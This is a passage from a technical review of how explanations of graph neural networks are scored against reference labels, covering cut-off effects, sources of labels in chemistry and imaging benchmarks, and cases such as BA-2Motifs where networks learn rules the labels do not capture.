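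$$\text{GEA}(\zeta, M^p) = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} J(M^g, M^p)$$

An explainer that highlights only one of the two rings can get a full score, which is right if the network needed only one. Averaging over both rings would have lowered its score because of an arbitrary choice in the labels.

But taking the maximum can reward an incomplete explanation. If the network used both rings, an explanation that marks all 12 atoms scores 6/12 = 0.5 against either ring, whereas one that marks a single ring scores 1. Adding the pair of rings to $\zeta$ would fix this, and Agarwal and colleagues include combinations of chemical groups for some other molecules. The score also doesn't show which reference matched, so an explainer can score well by marking the ring that the network ignored.

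More references also make a lucky match more likely. In the 100-edge example, a random choice of 25 edges has an average Jaccard index of 0.05 with one six-edge reference. With three separate six-edge references, the average best score is about 0.08. Scores on molecules with different numbers of valid explanations therefore aren't directly comparable.

Agarwal and colleagues kept the top 25% of elements for every explainer, which makes a perfect score impossible whenever the reference contains more or fewer elements than that. Their mutagenicity molecules average 29 atoms, so the cut-off keeps about seven. If the reference is a nitro group, which has three atoms, the best possible score is 3/7, or 0.43. Their benzene molecules average about 21 atoms, so the cut-off keeps about five, and the best possible score for a six-atom ring is 5/6, or 0.83. The highest scores they report are 0.085 for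 mutagenicity and 0.371 for benzene. Both are low, but the cut-off explains part of the difference between them.

A ceiling on scores applies to all explainers equally, so it can't explain the differences between them. On the library's main artificial dataset, SubgraphX, which searches over candidate subgraphs, scored 0.324 for node explanations, compared with 0.148 for random nodes and 0.102 for GNNExplainer.

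### What happens when the cut-off moves

Himmelhuber and colleagues measured how much the cut-off matters for GNNExplainer. They noticed first that papers used the word "accuracy" for quite different things, including AUC, the rate at which marked edges match labelled ones, and the proportion of explanations that are correct. They then computed several measures on the same explanations:

| Node explained | AUC | Precision-recall area | Recall, 6 edges kept | Recall, 20 edges kept |
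|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Middle of a house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of a house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| In a ring | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

(Their text defines recall in a way that would actually make it precision. The numbers fit ordinary recall, since precision can't reach 0.97 when 20 edges are kept and only six have labels.)

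GNNExplainer explains the middle nodes of houses almost perfectly and ring nodes badly when measured by AUC, but does about equally well on both when measured by precision-recall area. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the ring nodes sit in a sparse tree and probably have far fewer candidate edges, which raises the precision expected from random guessing. The last column also suggests that ring nodes have few candidate edges, since an explainer with an AUC of 0.71 is unlikely to recover 97% of the ring with 20 edges unless 20 edges is most of the candidates.

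For house nodes, keeping 20 edges raises recall but lowers precision. For nodes at the top of a house, recall rises from 0.65 to 0.98, but precision falls from about 0.65 to 0.29 because at least 14 of the 20 edges are wrong.

Keeping too few edges can also change the network's prediction. When Himmelhuber and colleagues kept only six edges and ran the network on those alone, its predicted class changed for 66% of the top nodes. Across BA-Shapes, they report changes for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations, 18% of PGExplainer's and 39% of those from CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for the smallest set of removals that changes a prediction. A subset can therefore overlap well with the labels and still fail to reproduce the prediction it is meant to explain. A changed prediction doesn't prove that the explainer chose badly, though, because the reduced graph is unlike those the network was trained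 on.

They recommend choosing the cut-off by searching on a separate set of explanations rather than taking it from the known motif. This still requires labels for that set, but the score reflects a rule that someone could apply to a new graph. Matching the reference size, as Groß and colleagues do, gives a cleaner comparison between explainers but an optimistic estimate of how well they would perform in use.

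### Which measure for which use

A chemist who will see six highlighted bonds needs those six to be right, so precision among the top six is the obvious measure, and A is the much better explainer. If the chemist will instead read down the list and stop when satisfied, average precision is a better measure because it doesn't fix the stopping point in advance.

An auditor looking for everything a model depends on, such as a watermark in a corner of an image, has the opposite priority, because missing an element is worse than checking a few extra ones. The right measure is recall at the number of elements the auditor has time to check. B ranks all six labelled edges in its first 16, while A needs 60 to include them all. An auditor with time to check 25 edges should therefore choose B, and in this case the top-25 Jaccard index favours the right method.

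If another program will use the explanation as a fixed set of edges, wrong and missing edges both do damage. Jaccard or F1 is then appropriate, provided it is computed at the cut-off that program will use. Evaluators who keep the same percentage of edges in every graph should report the highest attainable score next to the results.

Most papers in this field compare explainers with no particular use in mind. McDermott and colleagues' argument favours AUC in this case, since no ranking mistake is worse than another. AUC remains a common choice. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), for example, uses it as the main measure of explanation quality. But a researcher who reports only AUC would call A and B practically equal, and few people who had to use their explanations would agree. Adding average precision, the share of edges with labels and the score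 of a random ranking takes one more line in a table.

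## Where labels come from

AUC, average precision and the Jaccard index all compare importance scores with labels, so their results are only as meaningful as the labels. Benchmark builders have computed labels from a rule, taken them from chemists, or asked people to mark what matters, and a perfect score means something different in each case.

### Rules computed over molecules

Software can check in a fraction of a second whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and can list the ring's atoms. If a dataset's classes depend only on that check, the software can supply both the class labels and the reference explanations. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark this way in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* because asking people to label images or text is slow, expensive and subjective.

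Their classification tasks ask whether a molecule contains:

- a benzene ring
- a fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen)
- an unbranched carbon chain and a carbonyl group
- an amine, an ether and a benzene ring.

Rules that join conditions with "and" need balanced data. If most molecules with a fluoride also had a carbonyl group, a network could do well by looking for only one of them. McCloskey and colleagues therefore assembled the dataset with 1,200 molecules for each combination of present and absent groups.

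In another task, which has graded labels, a network predicts the output of the Crippen model. That model estimates how a compound divides between water and octanol by adding up a fixed weight for each type of atom, and a correct explanation should reproduce those weights. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues admit that a network could predict the total some other way, but think its accuracy makes this unlikely. McCloskey and colleagues' ADRB2 network gives reason to doubt that, because it classified held-out molecules perfectly without having learned the rule.

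They tried 195 configurations for each combination of network design, explainer and task, and compared explanations on the most accurate tenth. Integrated Gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) scored best. CAM applies to networks that end by adding up the nodes' numbers, and it scores each node by its contribution to the sum. Attention weights did poorly, as did the random scores they included as a control. The ranking is now mostly of historical interest, because the comparison left out GNNExplainer and all later methods.

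Some of their other findings have held up better. Explanation accuracy fell late in training, even in networks that weren't overfitting. Either the explainers got worse at explaining the network or the network came to rely on different atoms, but we can't tell which from labels that never change.

In a further experiment, the rule depended on one chemical group, P, but a growing share of the positive training molecules also contained a second group, Q. The networks drifted towards detecting P and Q together. The original labels marked only P as important, so an explainer that correctly reported this drift would have lost points. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues had engineered the drift, so they could score explanations against both groups instead. They found that CAM and Integrated Gradients followed the drift most reliably.

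Researchers still use these tasks. *NICE* includes the benzene, fluoride and carbon-chain ones. Groß and colleagues generate their own molecules by grafting a benzene ring with two halogen atoms onto real molecular scaffolds, so they know exactly which atoms to label.

### Molecules with nothing to mark

A molecule with a fluoride fails the rule if it has no carbonyl group. The missing group has no atoms to label, so AUC can't score the explanation, and most benchmarks drop such molecules. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) score them separately in *B-XAIC Dataset*.

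B-XAIC contains 50,000 real molecules from ChEMBL, a public database, and seven yes-or-no tasks. Three of the tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogens, respectively. The fourth is to detect indole, a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring with a nitrogen in it. The fifth is to detect any of the patterns in PAINS, a list of 480 that are known to cause false positives in laboratory screens. The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

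When the pattern is present, Proszewska and colleagues compute an AUC against its atoms. When it is absent, they reason that no atom should stand out, so they check for outliers. An atom is an outlier if its score falls outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. The explanation gets a score of 1 if it has no outliers and 0 otherwise. The table gives results for some of the explainers, averaged over the seven tasks. The last row comes from a calculation rather than an experiment.

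| Explainer | Nothing to mark: share without outliers | Pattern present: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Same score for every atom | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Integrated Gradients finds patterns well, but on average it also singles out atoms in 61% of the molecules that contain no pattern. PGExplainer, which scores edges, had the best edge AUC, 0.72, but produced outliers in 98% of the molecules without a pattern. A benchmark that scored only molecules with a pattern would not have detected these false positives.

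The two columns shouldn't be averaged, because an explainer that gives every atom the same score is useless, yet it would average 0.75 and beat 11 of the 14 node explainers that Proszewska and colleagues tested. They report averages but warn that a high one can hide a weakness. The outlier test also ignores the size of a difference. If 33 atoms score exactly 0 and one scores 0.001, the last atom counts as an outlier.

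Proszewska and colleagues mostly blame low scores on the explainers, because the network they explain has an F1 above 92% on every task. They also replaced the labelled atoms with carbon, and F1 fell from nearly 100% to below 1% on the boron, phosphorus and halogen tasks, and from 94% to 40% on PAINS. This suggests that the network depends heavily on those atoms.

Poor explanations on the large-ring task may arise because the network never learned the task. Only 5.7% of the molecules have a large ring, and the 92% figure weights each class by its size, so a network that always answered "no" would score about 91.6%. With the classes weighted equally, the network's F1 is 70%, which implies an F1 of roughly 44% on the molecules that do have a large ring.

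Even so, B-XAIC's labels are about as clear as labels on real molecules get. Proszewska and colleagues call the benchmark a "unit test", which fits because an explainer that can't find a boron atom is unlikely to explain toxicity. But an explainer that succeeds on simple rules may still fail on properties that depend on interactions between many atoms.

### Borrowing labels from chemists

Each molecule's mutagenicity class comes from a laboratory test on *Salmonella* bacteria, not from a written rule. The test doesn't show which atoms were responsible, so researchers who want atom labels have to infer them.

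Luo and colleagues observed that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so they treated the rings as background and the nitro (NO2) and amino (NH2) groups as the motifs. *DEGREE* (2023) applies the same idea to edges. It labels nitrogen–oxygen and nitrogen–hydrogen bonds important and all others unimportant, so selecting the bond that attaches a nitro group to its ring counts as an error.

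Both papers score explanations only for mutagenic molecules, on the view that no particular feature makes a molecule safe. An explainer could therefore mark nitrogen groups in molecules the network classifies as harmless without being penalized. B-XAIC's outlier test is meant to catch this kind of error, but it requires molecules known to have nothing to mark, and a laboratory result can't establish that.

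The belief is also incomplete. *PAGE* (2024) shows a mutagenic molecule with none of the usual motifs. *D4Explainer* (2023) reports that molecules with three or more fused rings are more likely to be mutagenic than those with one or two, which is evidence against treating rings as background. *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction* (Khasanova and Tetko, 2026) illustrates other warning signs, including epoxides (three-membered rings containing an oxygen). If a network relies on the epoxide in a molecule that also has an amino group, a faithful explanation is wrong according to the usual labels.

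Khasanova and Tetko trained the same kind of network on rule-based labels and on mutagenicity. When the task was to detect functional groups, the network's AUC was 1.0 and four of the five explainers concentrated on the right atoms, while Grad-CAM spread importance to neighbouring atoms. On mutagenicity the AUC was 0.85, and in the paper's examples the explainers still found substructures known to signal mutagenicity. Khasanova and Tetko then flipped some of the training labels at random. The explainers agreed less as the network got worse, and agreement dropped sharply once its AUC fell to about 0.65.

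Agreement between methods is a weak substitute for correctness, though. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT stayed close to one another at every noise level, probably because their calculations are similar.

### The wrong MUTAG

Luo and colleagues and *DEGREE* both call their 4,337 molecules MUTAG, but the original MUTAG is a different dataset. *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, describes the original as 188 nitro compounds that Debnath and colleagues published in 1991, 125 with high mutagenic activity and 63 with little or none. *Molecular Representation Learning via Heterogeneous Motif Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists MUTAG separately from Mutagenicity, which it credits to Kazius and colleagues (2005).

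The dataset of 4,337 molecules is Mutagenicity. *MAGE* (2024) labels it "Mutag" in a table, which lists 4,337 graphs averaging 30.32 nodes and 30.77 edges, but calls it Mutagenicity in the text and cites Kazius. *NICE* gives the same figures under the name Mutagenicity.

This matters because researchers have applied claims about the chemistry of one dataset to the other. Every compound in the original MUTAG is a nitro compound, so having a nitro group can't separate its two classes, even if it can in the larger set.

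The mix-up also undermines the claim that amino groups barely affect the 4,337 labels. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* bases that claim on work by Debnath and colleagues. Their work covers the 188 compounds, so it can't establish how the molecules in a collection published 14 years later were tested. Amino groups may affect the larger set's labels, and an explainer that marks an amino group may be right.

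The same paper offers a fix that works despite the mistake. It keeps only the mutagenic molecules that contain a nitro group on a benzene ring and the non-mutagenic molecules that don't. In this filtered set, the pattern matches the class perfectly, whatever the underlying chemistry. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the set, and found that deleting a single bond could flip the network's prediction for every mutagenic molecule. But filtering removes every molecule that contradicts the belief, and those are the ones where an explanation might have taught a chemist something.

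### Asking people to mark what matters

Labels for text and photographs often come from people because there is no rule for computing them. ERASER, a collection of language datasets released in 2020, uses rationales, which are the words or sentences that people marked as supporting each answer. Image benchmarks use outlines of objects. In both cases the label records what a person considers good evidence.

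A network may use different evidence than a person would. A person will probably mark "superb" as evidence that a film review is positive, while the network may have relied on the name of a director whose films usually get good reviews. An explainer that correctly marks the director's name then loses points. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that people cannot supply the true explanation of a model.

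Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that scoring explanations against human outlines mainly evaluates the model. They took a network that detects lung conditions in chest X-rays and trained two copies of it, one so that its explanations fell inside outlines drawn by radiologists and the other so that they fell outside. They used the same explainer, Grad-CAM, for every model. The hit rate below is the share of images where the most strongly marked point lies inside the outline.

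| Condition | Network | AUC for detecting it | Grad-CAM hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Trained away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Trained towards the outlines | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Trained away from the outlines | 0.87 | 0.00 |

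Judged by these hit rates, Grad-CAM would seem excellent or worthless depending on the network. Earlier work had found that popular explainers match radiologists' outlines poorly, and Baniecki and colleagues suggest this may be because the networks relied on the wrong parts of the images.

Their experiment doesn't quite prove this. The extra training rewarded the networks for producing certain explanations, so it may have changed the heat map more than the evidence behind the diagnosis. In that case the hit rate measures how easily someone can manipulate Grad-CAM, which is no better. The effect was also usually smaller in a larger test with other explainers and networks, where they measured the share of top-ranked pixels inside the outlines. The gap between the two kinds of training was below 0.1 in 19 of the 23 combinations they report.

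Comparing several explainers on one network removes the differences between networks, but if the network relies on something outside the outline, the most faithful explainer gets the lowest score.

### Labelled regions that stand out

Some explainers favour bright, sharp areas, and the tumours and other objects that people outline are often brighter or sharper than their surroundings. These explainers can therefore also score well for a reason that has little to do with what the network learned.

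Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with a translucent watermark and 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each had it, so it carried no information. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, with an AUC of 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 on those where the watermark was uninformative.

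The researchers then showed every network the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and measured how much importance five explainers assigned to the watermark's area. If explanations reflect what a network has learned, the explainers should assign the watermark much more importance for networks that had used it as a clue.

The photographs a network had trained on hardly affected how much importance the explainers gave to the watermark's area. That area received about twice the average importance per pixel when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the explainer. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue or an uninformative mark in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced a similar pattern.

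Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had the high numbers. The pictures looked the same and the networks classified them about as well, but three of the five explainers now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. (For one of the three, Integrated Gradients, this happened only with networks that had seen watermarks in training.)

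The study does not show that explainers ignore the network. Networks trained without watermarks did worse when half the photographs had one (their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87), so the watermark affected them too, and an explainer that marked it wasn't necessarily wrong. The study also covers only one standard type of image network, with the explainers at their default settings. The comparison between the useful and uninformative watermarks is harder to dismiss, because both groups of networks were trained on many watermarked photographs, but only one group learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog.

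This inflates benchmark scores. Suppose a radiologist outlines a tumour that is brighter than 90% of the rest of the scan. Ranking pixels by brightness then gets an AUC of 0.9 without any network. An explainer that favours bright pixels will also benefit, and it will score highest on the images where the label is easiest to see. Clark and colleagues give the example of artificial lesions inserted into medical images, and call for benchmarks whose important features blend into the background.

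### Why human labels are still worth having

A faithful explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. If a heat map marks scattered pixels that a radiologist can't connect to any structure in the lung, she can't use it to check the diagnosis, even if those pixels did drive the network's output. *FunnyBirds* (2023), an artificial image benchmark, criticises pixel-by-pixel evaluations for a related reason, which is that people see images in terms of concepts. When an explanation agrees with marks made by people, that is evidence that people can at least recognise what it highlights.

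Human labels also suit some decisions well. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system gets the network and the explainer together, and would reasonably prefer a pair whose explanations highlight the diseased tissue. A low score is a sign that something is wrong with the pair, and the hospital doesn't need to know which half is at fault. Baniecki and colleagues recommend evaluating the pair this way.

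The case for scoring explanations against human annotations is much weaker when the purpose is to discover something people don't already know. Clark and colleagues warn that an explainer tuned to highlight annotated lesions may miss a real signal that the annotators never noticed. An auditor searching for a watermark or another shortcut has the same problem, because nobody would have marked it as good evidence.

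The table lists these sources alongside planted motifs and models that researchers build so they know which inputs matter. Only the labels for these purpose-built models describe the model itself.

| Source of labels | What a label means | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Motif planted in an artificial graph | This pattern determined the class when someone built the graph | Almost nothing, but the graphs are unrealistic |
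| Rule computed over molecules | These atoms satisfy the rule that set the class | Almost nothing, but only for properties that software can check |
| Scientific belief | Scientists link this group to the measured property | Little to apply, but it rests on years of laboratory work and has unlabelled exceptions |
| Scientific belief, with exceptions filtered out | This pattern matches the class in every molecule kept | Loss of the molecules that contradict the belief |
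| Words or outlines marked by people | A person would point here | Many hours of work, by specialists in fields such as radiology |
| Model built for the purpose | The model computes its output from these inputs | Building the model, which may behave unlike an ordinary trained one |

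## Checking whether the model uses the labelled parts

Scoring explanations against labels only makes sense if the network relies on the labelled parts. Otherwise a faithful explanation loses points, and an unfaithful one can score well by marking the labelled parts.

Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, set up the second error. In their MixMotif dataset, they can make the type of base graph correlate with the type of motif, so a network can classify by the base graph instead. PGExplainer gave similar explanations for networks trained on biased and clean data, and both sets of explanations closely matched the motifs. Nobody knows exactly what the biased network used, but a good explainer should have shown some sign of the bias. PGExplainer would still have scored well on a benchmark that compares explanations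 with motif labels.

*BAGEL* warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the labelled truth in its decision. Planted motifs are still a standard test, and Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) used them as the ground truth in a study of four explainers for breast cancer data.

### Solving BA-2Motifs by counting edges

Luo and colleagues introduced the BA-2Motifs dataset along with PGExplainer. The dataset contains 1,000 graphs, each with a 20-node Barabási–Albert base and a five-node motif attached. The motif is a house in half of the graphs and a ring, called a cycle, in the other half. The network has to classify each graph by its motif, and the motif is the reference explanation.

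A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so a graph with a house has 26 edges and a graph with a cycle has 25. A node's degree is the number of edges that meet it, and each edge meets two nodes. The average degree across the 25 nodes is therefore 2 × 26 / 25 = 2.08 with a house and 2 × 25 / 25 = 2.00 with a cycle. A network can classify every graph correctly by counting edges, without recognising either motif.

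Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found this rule while comparing three kinds of network. Two, GIN and GC, learn separate weights for each round of message passing. The third, GESN, keeps its message-passing weights random and trains only the final classifier. All three reached 100% accuracy on the training, validation and test graphs.

The researchers then scored the same explanations against two sets of labels. The first set marked the nodes of the motif, as is usual. The second marked the nodes with many links, since these raise the average degree above 2. The table gives the AUCs for BA-2Motifs.

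| Network | CAM, motif labels | CAM, degree labels | Integrated Gradients, motif labels | Integrated Gradients, degree labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.769 | 1.0 | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| GC | 0.843 | 0.965 | 0.893 | 0.958 |

CAM's score on GESN is mediocre with motif labels and perfect with degree labels. Integrated Gradients' score on GIN drops from perfect with motif labels to worse than chance with degree labels. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule, while GIN and GC learned the motifs.

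The conclusion about GC doesn't fit their numbers for this dataset, since both explainers match the degree labels better. The explainers also disagree on a second dataset, BA2grid, where the network has to detect a 3-by-3 grid. CAM on GIN matches the motif labels better (0.954 against 0.822), while Integrated Gradients matches the degree labels better (1.0 against 0.863). Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to the way gradients behave when the node features are meaningless. They may be right, but their method is circular, because they use explainers to find out which rule the network learned and would need to know the rule to decide which explainer to trust.

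The degree labels are also easy to match, because any explainer that ranks nodes by their number of links gets an AUC of exactly 1, whether or not it uses the model. And an average degree depends on every edge in the graph, so others could reasonably disagree with marking only the well-connected nodes.

### The same design can learn either rule

Better evidence comes from *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, in which the same three researchers varied the number of message-passing rounds. They kept only designs with an average accuracy above 90%, and used CAM to explain them. They also added PNA, a kind of network that scales each node's incoming messages by its degree. These are the average AUCs on BA-2Motifs:

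| Network | Labels | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Motif | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| GIN | Degree | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GC | Motif | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GC | Degree | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| PNA | Motif | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| PNA | Degree | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

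Every node in BA-2Motifs starts with the same numbers, so after one round a node's list can only reflect how many links it has (its degree). A network in the one-round column that classifies these graphs well must therefore be using degrees. The explainers alone could not have established this. We know it without trusting CAM, and CAM's explanations agree with it.

But a benchmark with motif labels would give CAM 0.78 on the one-round network. That is close to the 0.769 that CAM scored on GESN in the first study, which supports the view that GESN was using degrees too. With the same labels, CAM would score 0.96 on a five-round GIN. A reader who saw only the 0.78 and the 0.96 would probably conclude that CAM works better on deeper networks, when the difference may be in what the networks learned.

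Depth doesn't fully determine the rule. For two-round GINs, the researchers found that the preferred rule varied with the overall size of the learned weights, so two training runs of the same design can end up with different rules. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which GINs were substantially harder for explainers than the plain graph convolutional network. Some of that difficulty could arise because the GINs learned rules that the labels don't cover.

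### Other ways the labels can miss

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) had already warned about this problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they found several faults in the older artificial benchmarks.

One fault arises when a network has a default answer. For example, it can output "cycle" whenever it doesn't detect a house. Such a network doesn't detect cycles, so an explainer has no cycle detection to find. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *DT+GNN*, found a network that does this on BA-2Motifs. They built a graph network whose updates are small decision trees, so people can read the rule it learned. Its final tree outputs "house" if at least five nodes are in a state that signals a house, and "cycle" otherwise. For a graph with a house, explanations derived from the trees mark the whole house.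 For a graph with a cycle, they give only one node of the cycle a high score, which the benchmark would count as a bad explanation.

A second fault is redundant evidence, where the labels cover more than the network needs. In the binary tree under Tree-Cycles, only the root has two links, so almost any other node with two links must belong to a ring. Müller and colleagues trained a network that first finds the nodes with two links and then their neighbours, which is enough to tell the ring nodes from the tree nodes. After two rounds, no node has received information from the opposite side of its six-node ring.

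This can greatly lower a faithful explainer's score. Such a network doesn't use two of the ring's six edges, so a faithful explainer gives them zero. Even if it ranks the other four edges above everything else, the two unused edges tie with all the unlabelled edges, and the AUC is at most 5/6, or 0.83. An explainer that marked the whole ring would get 1. Similarly, in Tree-Grid, a corner node never received information from the opposite corner.

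Some benchmarks also give good scores to trivial explanations, such as the nearest nodes or the nodes ranked highest by personalised PageRank. This method scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps restarting at the node being explained. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that Amara and colleagues tested such baselines in 2022 on the artificial datasets that followed GNNExplainer, and that the baselines almost always beat the purpose-built explainers. A good score on those datasets is therefore poor evidence that an explainer has found out anything about the network.

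The remaining faults come from the network. A weak network may not have learned the rule, in which case an explainer can't find it. Müller and colleagues' GIN classified 81% of the molecules in Mutagenicity correctly, and nobody should expect the usual chemical groups to explain the other 19%. The network's design can also lead it to use unlabelled parts of the graph. This seems to happen with PNA, which uses node degrees in every round and whose explanations matched the degree labels at every depth.

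Müller and colleagues also read the rule that their network learned for the original MUTAG dataset. The rule counts atoms with three neighbours that each have at least two links, and outputs "mutagenic" if there are four or more such atoms. It gets 89% of the molecules right without identifying nitro groups, which papers have used as the reference explanation. Their network is unusual, so an ordinary GIN may have learned a different rule. But the two kinds of network were about equally accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the chemical explanation.

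### Tasks in which every labelled edge matters

Faber and colleagues proposed three replacement benchmarks, named infection, community and saturation in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. By default, the code repeats the whole experiment ten times, so the results should reflect some of the variation between trained networks, which the older error bars mostly left out.

In the infection task, some nodes of a random directed graph are infected, and the network predicts how many steps each node is from the nearest infected one. The reference explanation is the shortest path. He and colleagues used graphs with 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and grouped all nodes five or more steps away into one class. They explained predictions only for nodes with a single shortest path, and left out the class of distant nodes because it has no path to mark.

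These restrictions give the infection dataset an advantage over the house and ring datasets. If there is only one shortest path, deleting any of its edges lengthens the distance and so changes the right answer. The altered graph is still the same kind of random graph. A network that stays accurate on such graphs has to respond to every labelled edge, which was not true of the six edges in a ring. The labels are still incomplete, because the answer "three steps" also depends on there being no closer infected node.

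He and colleagues trained a four-round network that reached perfect accuracy on the test graph. Their explanation method, which computes the path with the largest contribution to the output, recovered 99.07% of the reference paths. An earlier method that approximates the same calculation recovered 91.12%. Such a close match would be surprising if the network used something other than these paths.

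The Saturation graph, also called negative evidence, has 10 red nodes, 10 blue nodes and 1,980 white ones. The network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. He and colleagues used a one-round linear network with no constant term, so it could not have a default answer. For a node in the red class, links to red neighbours count in favour, links to blue neighbours count against, and links to white neighbours don't matter.

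GNNExplainer gave both blue and white links a score of zero. It looks for links that support the prediction, so it can't distinguish evidence against the prediction from irrelevant links. Suppose a node has 5 red neighbours, 3 blue and 40 white, and the benchmark labels all eight red and blue links important. GNNExplainer would rank the red links first and leave the blue ones tied with the white, for an AUC of 0.81. If only the red links were labelled important, its AUC would be 1. A binary label can't record whether an important link counts for or against the prediction.

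He and colleagues remedied this by running GNNExplainer a second time for the opposite class. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave almost the same result as the edge gradients (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When they added green as a third colour, however, the gradients stopped marking the other colours as evidence against the class being explained. A network with three outputs can collect evidence for each colour separately, so this small change in the task changed which links the explanation should mark.

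No explainer that Faber and colleagues tested did well on all three benchmarks. The gradient methods gave mixed results, and GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did poorly.

### What ShapeGGen can guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues agree that a trained network may use an entirely different rationale from the labelled one. They say ShapeGGen, which generates GraphXAI's artificial graphs, addresses this by avoiding redundant evidence, weak networks and trivial explanations.

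ShapeGGen grows many small subgraphs, each around its own motif, and joins them with random links. It rejects any link that would put too many motifs next to one node. The standard version, SG-Base, starts from 1,200 house-shaped motifs and has 13,150 nodes. Every node is next to one or two houses, and the network predicts how many. This improves on BA-Shapes because every node has at least one house to find, but the labels still have problems.

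A node's class depends only on the houses next to it, but the reference explanation marks every house node within three steps. This is another case of redundant evidence, because an explainer loses points for leaving out a house three steps away even though that house doesn't affect the correct class.

A network could also partly classify nodes without finding any houses, because ShapeGGen generates four of each node's 11 features from the node's class. Agarwal and colleagues label these four features as important in a separate test of feature explanations. And the generator can't ensure that a network learns well, since that depends on the network's design and training.

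Their results give some indication of what the network used. They report accuracy, which compares the top 25% of elements with the labels, and unfaithfulness, which measures how far the network's prediction moves when they keep only the elements that the explainer marked (0 means no change). When they kept a random quarter of the features, unfaithfulness was only 0.016, which suggests that the network hardly used the features. If so, nobody could find the four labelled features by studying the network. The best explainer's accuracy on features was 0.306, compared with 0.281 for random masks.

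For nodes and edges, the results on SG-Base were:

| Explainer | Node accuracy | Node unfaithfulness | Edge accuracy | Edge unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.271 | 0.548 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.135 | 0.419 |

For nodes, SubgraphX is best on both measures, which is consistent with the network using the houses. For edges, the two measures give opposite rankings. SubgraphX matches the labels best but preserves the prediction worse than random edges do, while PGExplainer matches the labels worst and preserves the prediction best. Either the network relies on edges outside the labelled set, or cutting the graph down to a few edges makes the network behave erratically.

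The same thing happens with the benzene molecules. Integrated Gradients preserved the prediction best, with an unfaithfulness of 0.182, but its accuracy was 0.044, lower than the 0.108 for random atoms.

SubgraphX also had the highest node accuracy, 0.383, when a graph convolutional network replaced GIN. But the random baseline fell from 0.148 to 0.075. Random masks don't depend on the network, so something else must have changed between the two experiments, and their accuracies can't safely be compared. Agarwal and colleagues also found explanations about 60% less unfaithful when the motif was a triangle than when it was a house. That comparison doesn't use the labels, so faults in the labels can't have caused the difference.

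The table would have been much more useful with a row showing how much the prediction changes when the network is run on the reference explanation alone. A small change would have been evidence that the network uses the houses. *GInX-Eval* (2023) includes such a row, along with random and inverted explanations.

### Looking for rival rules

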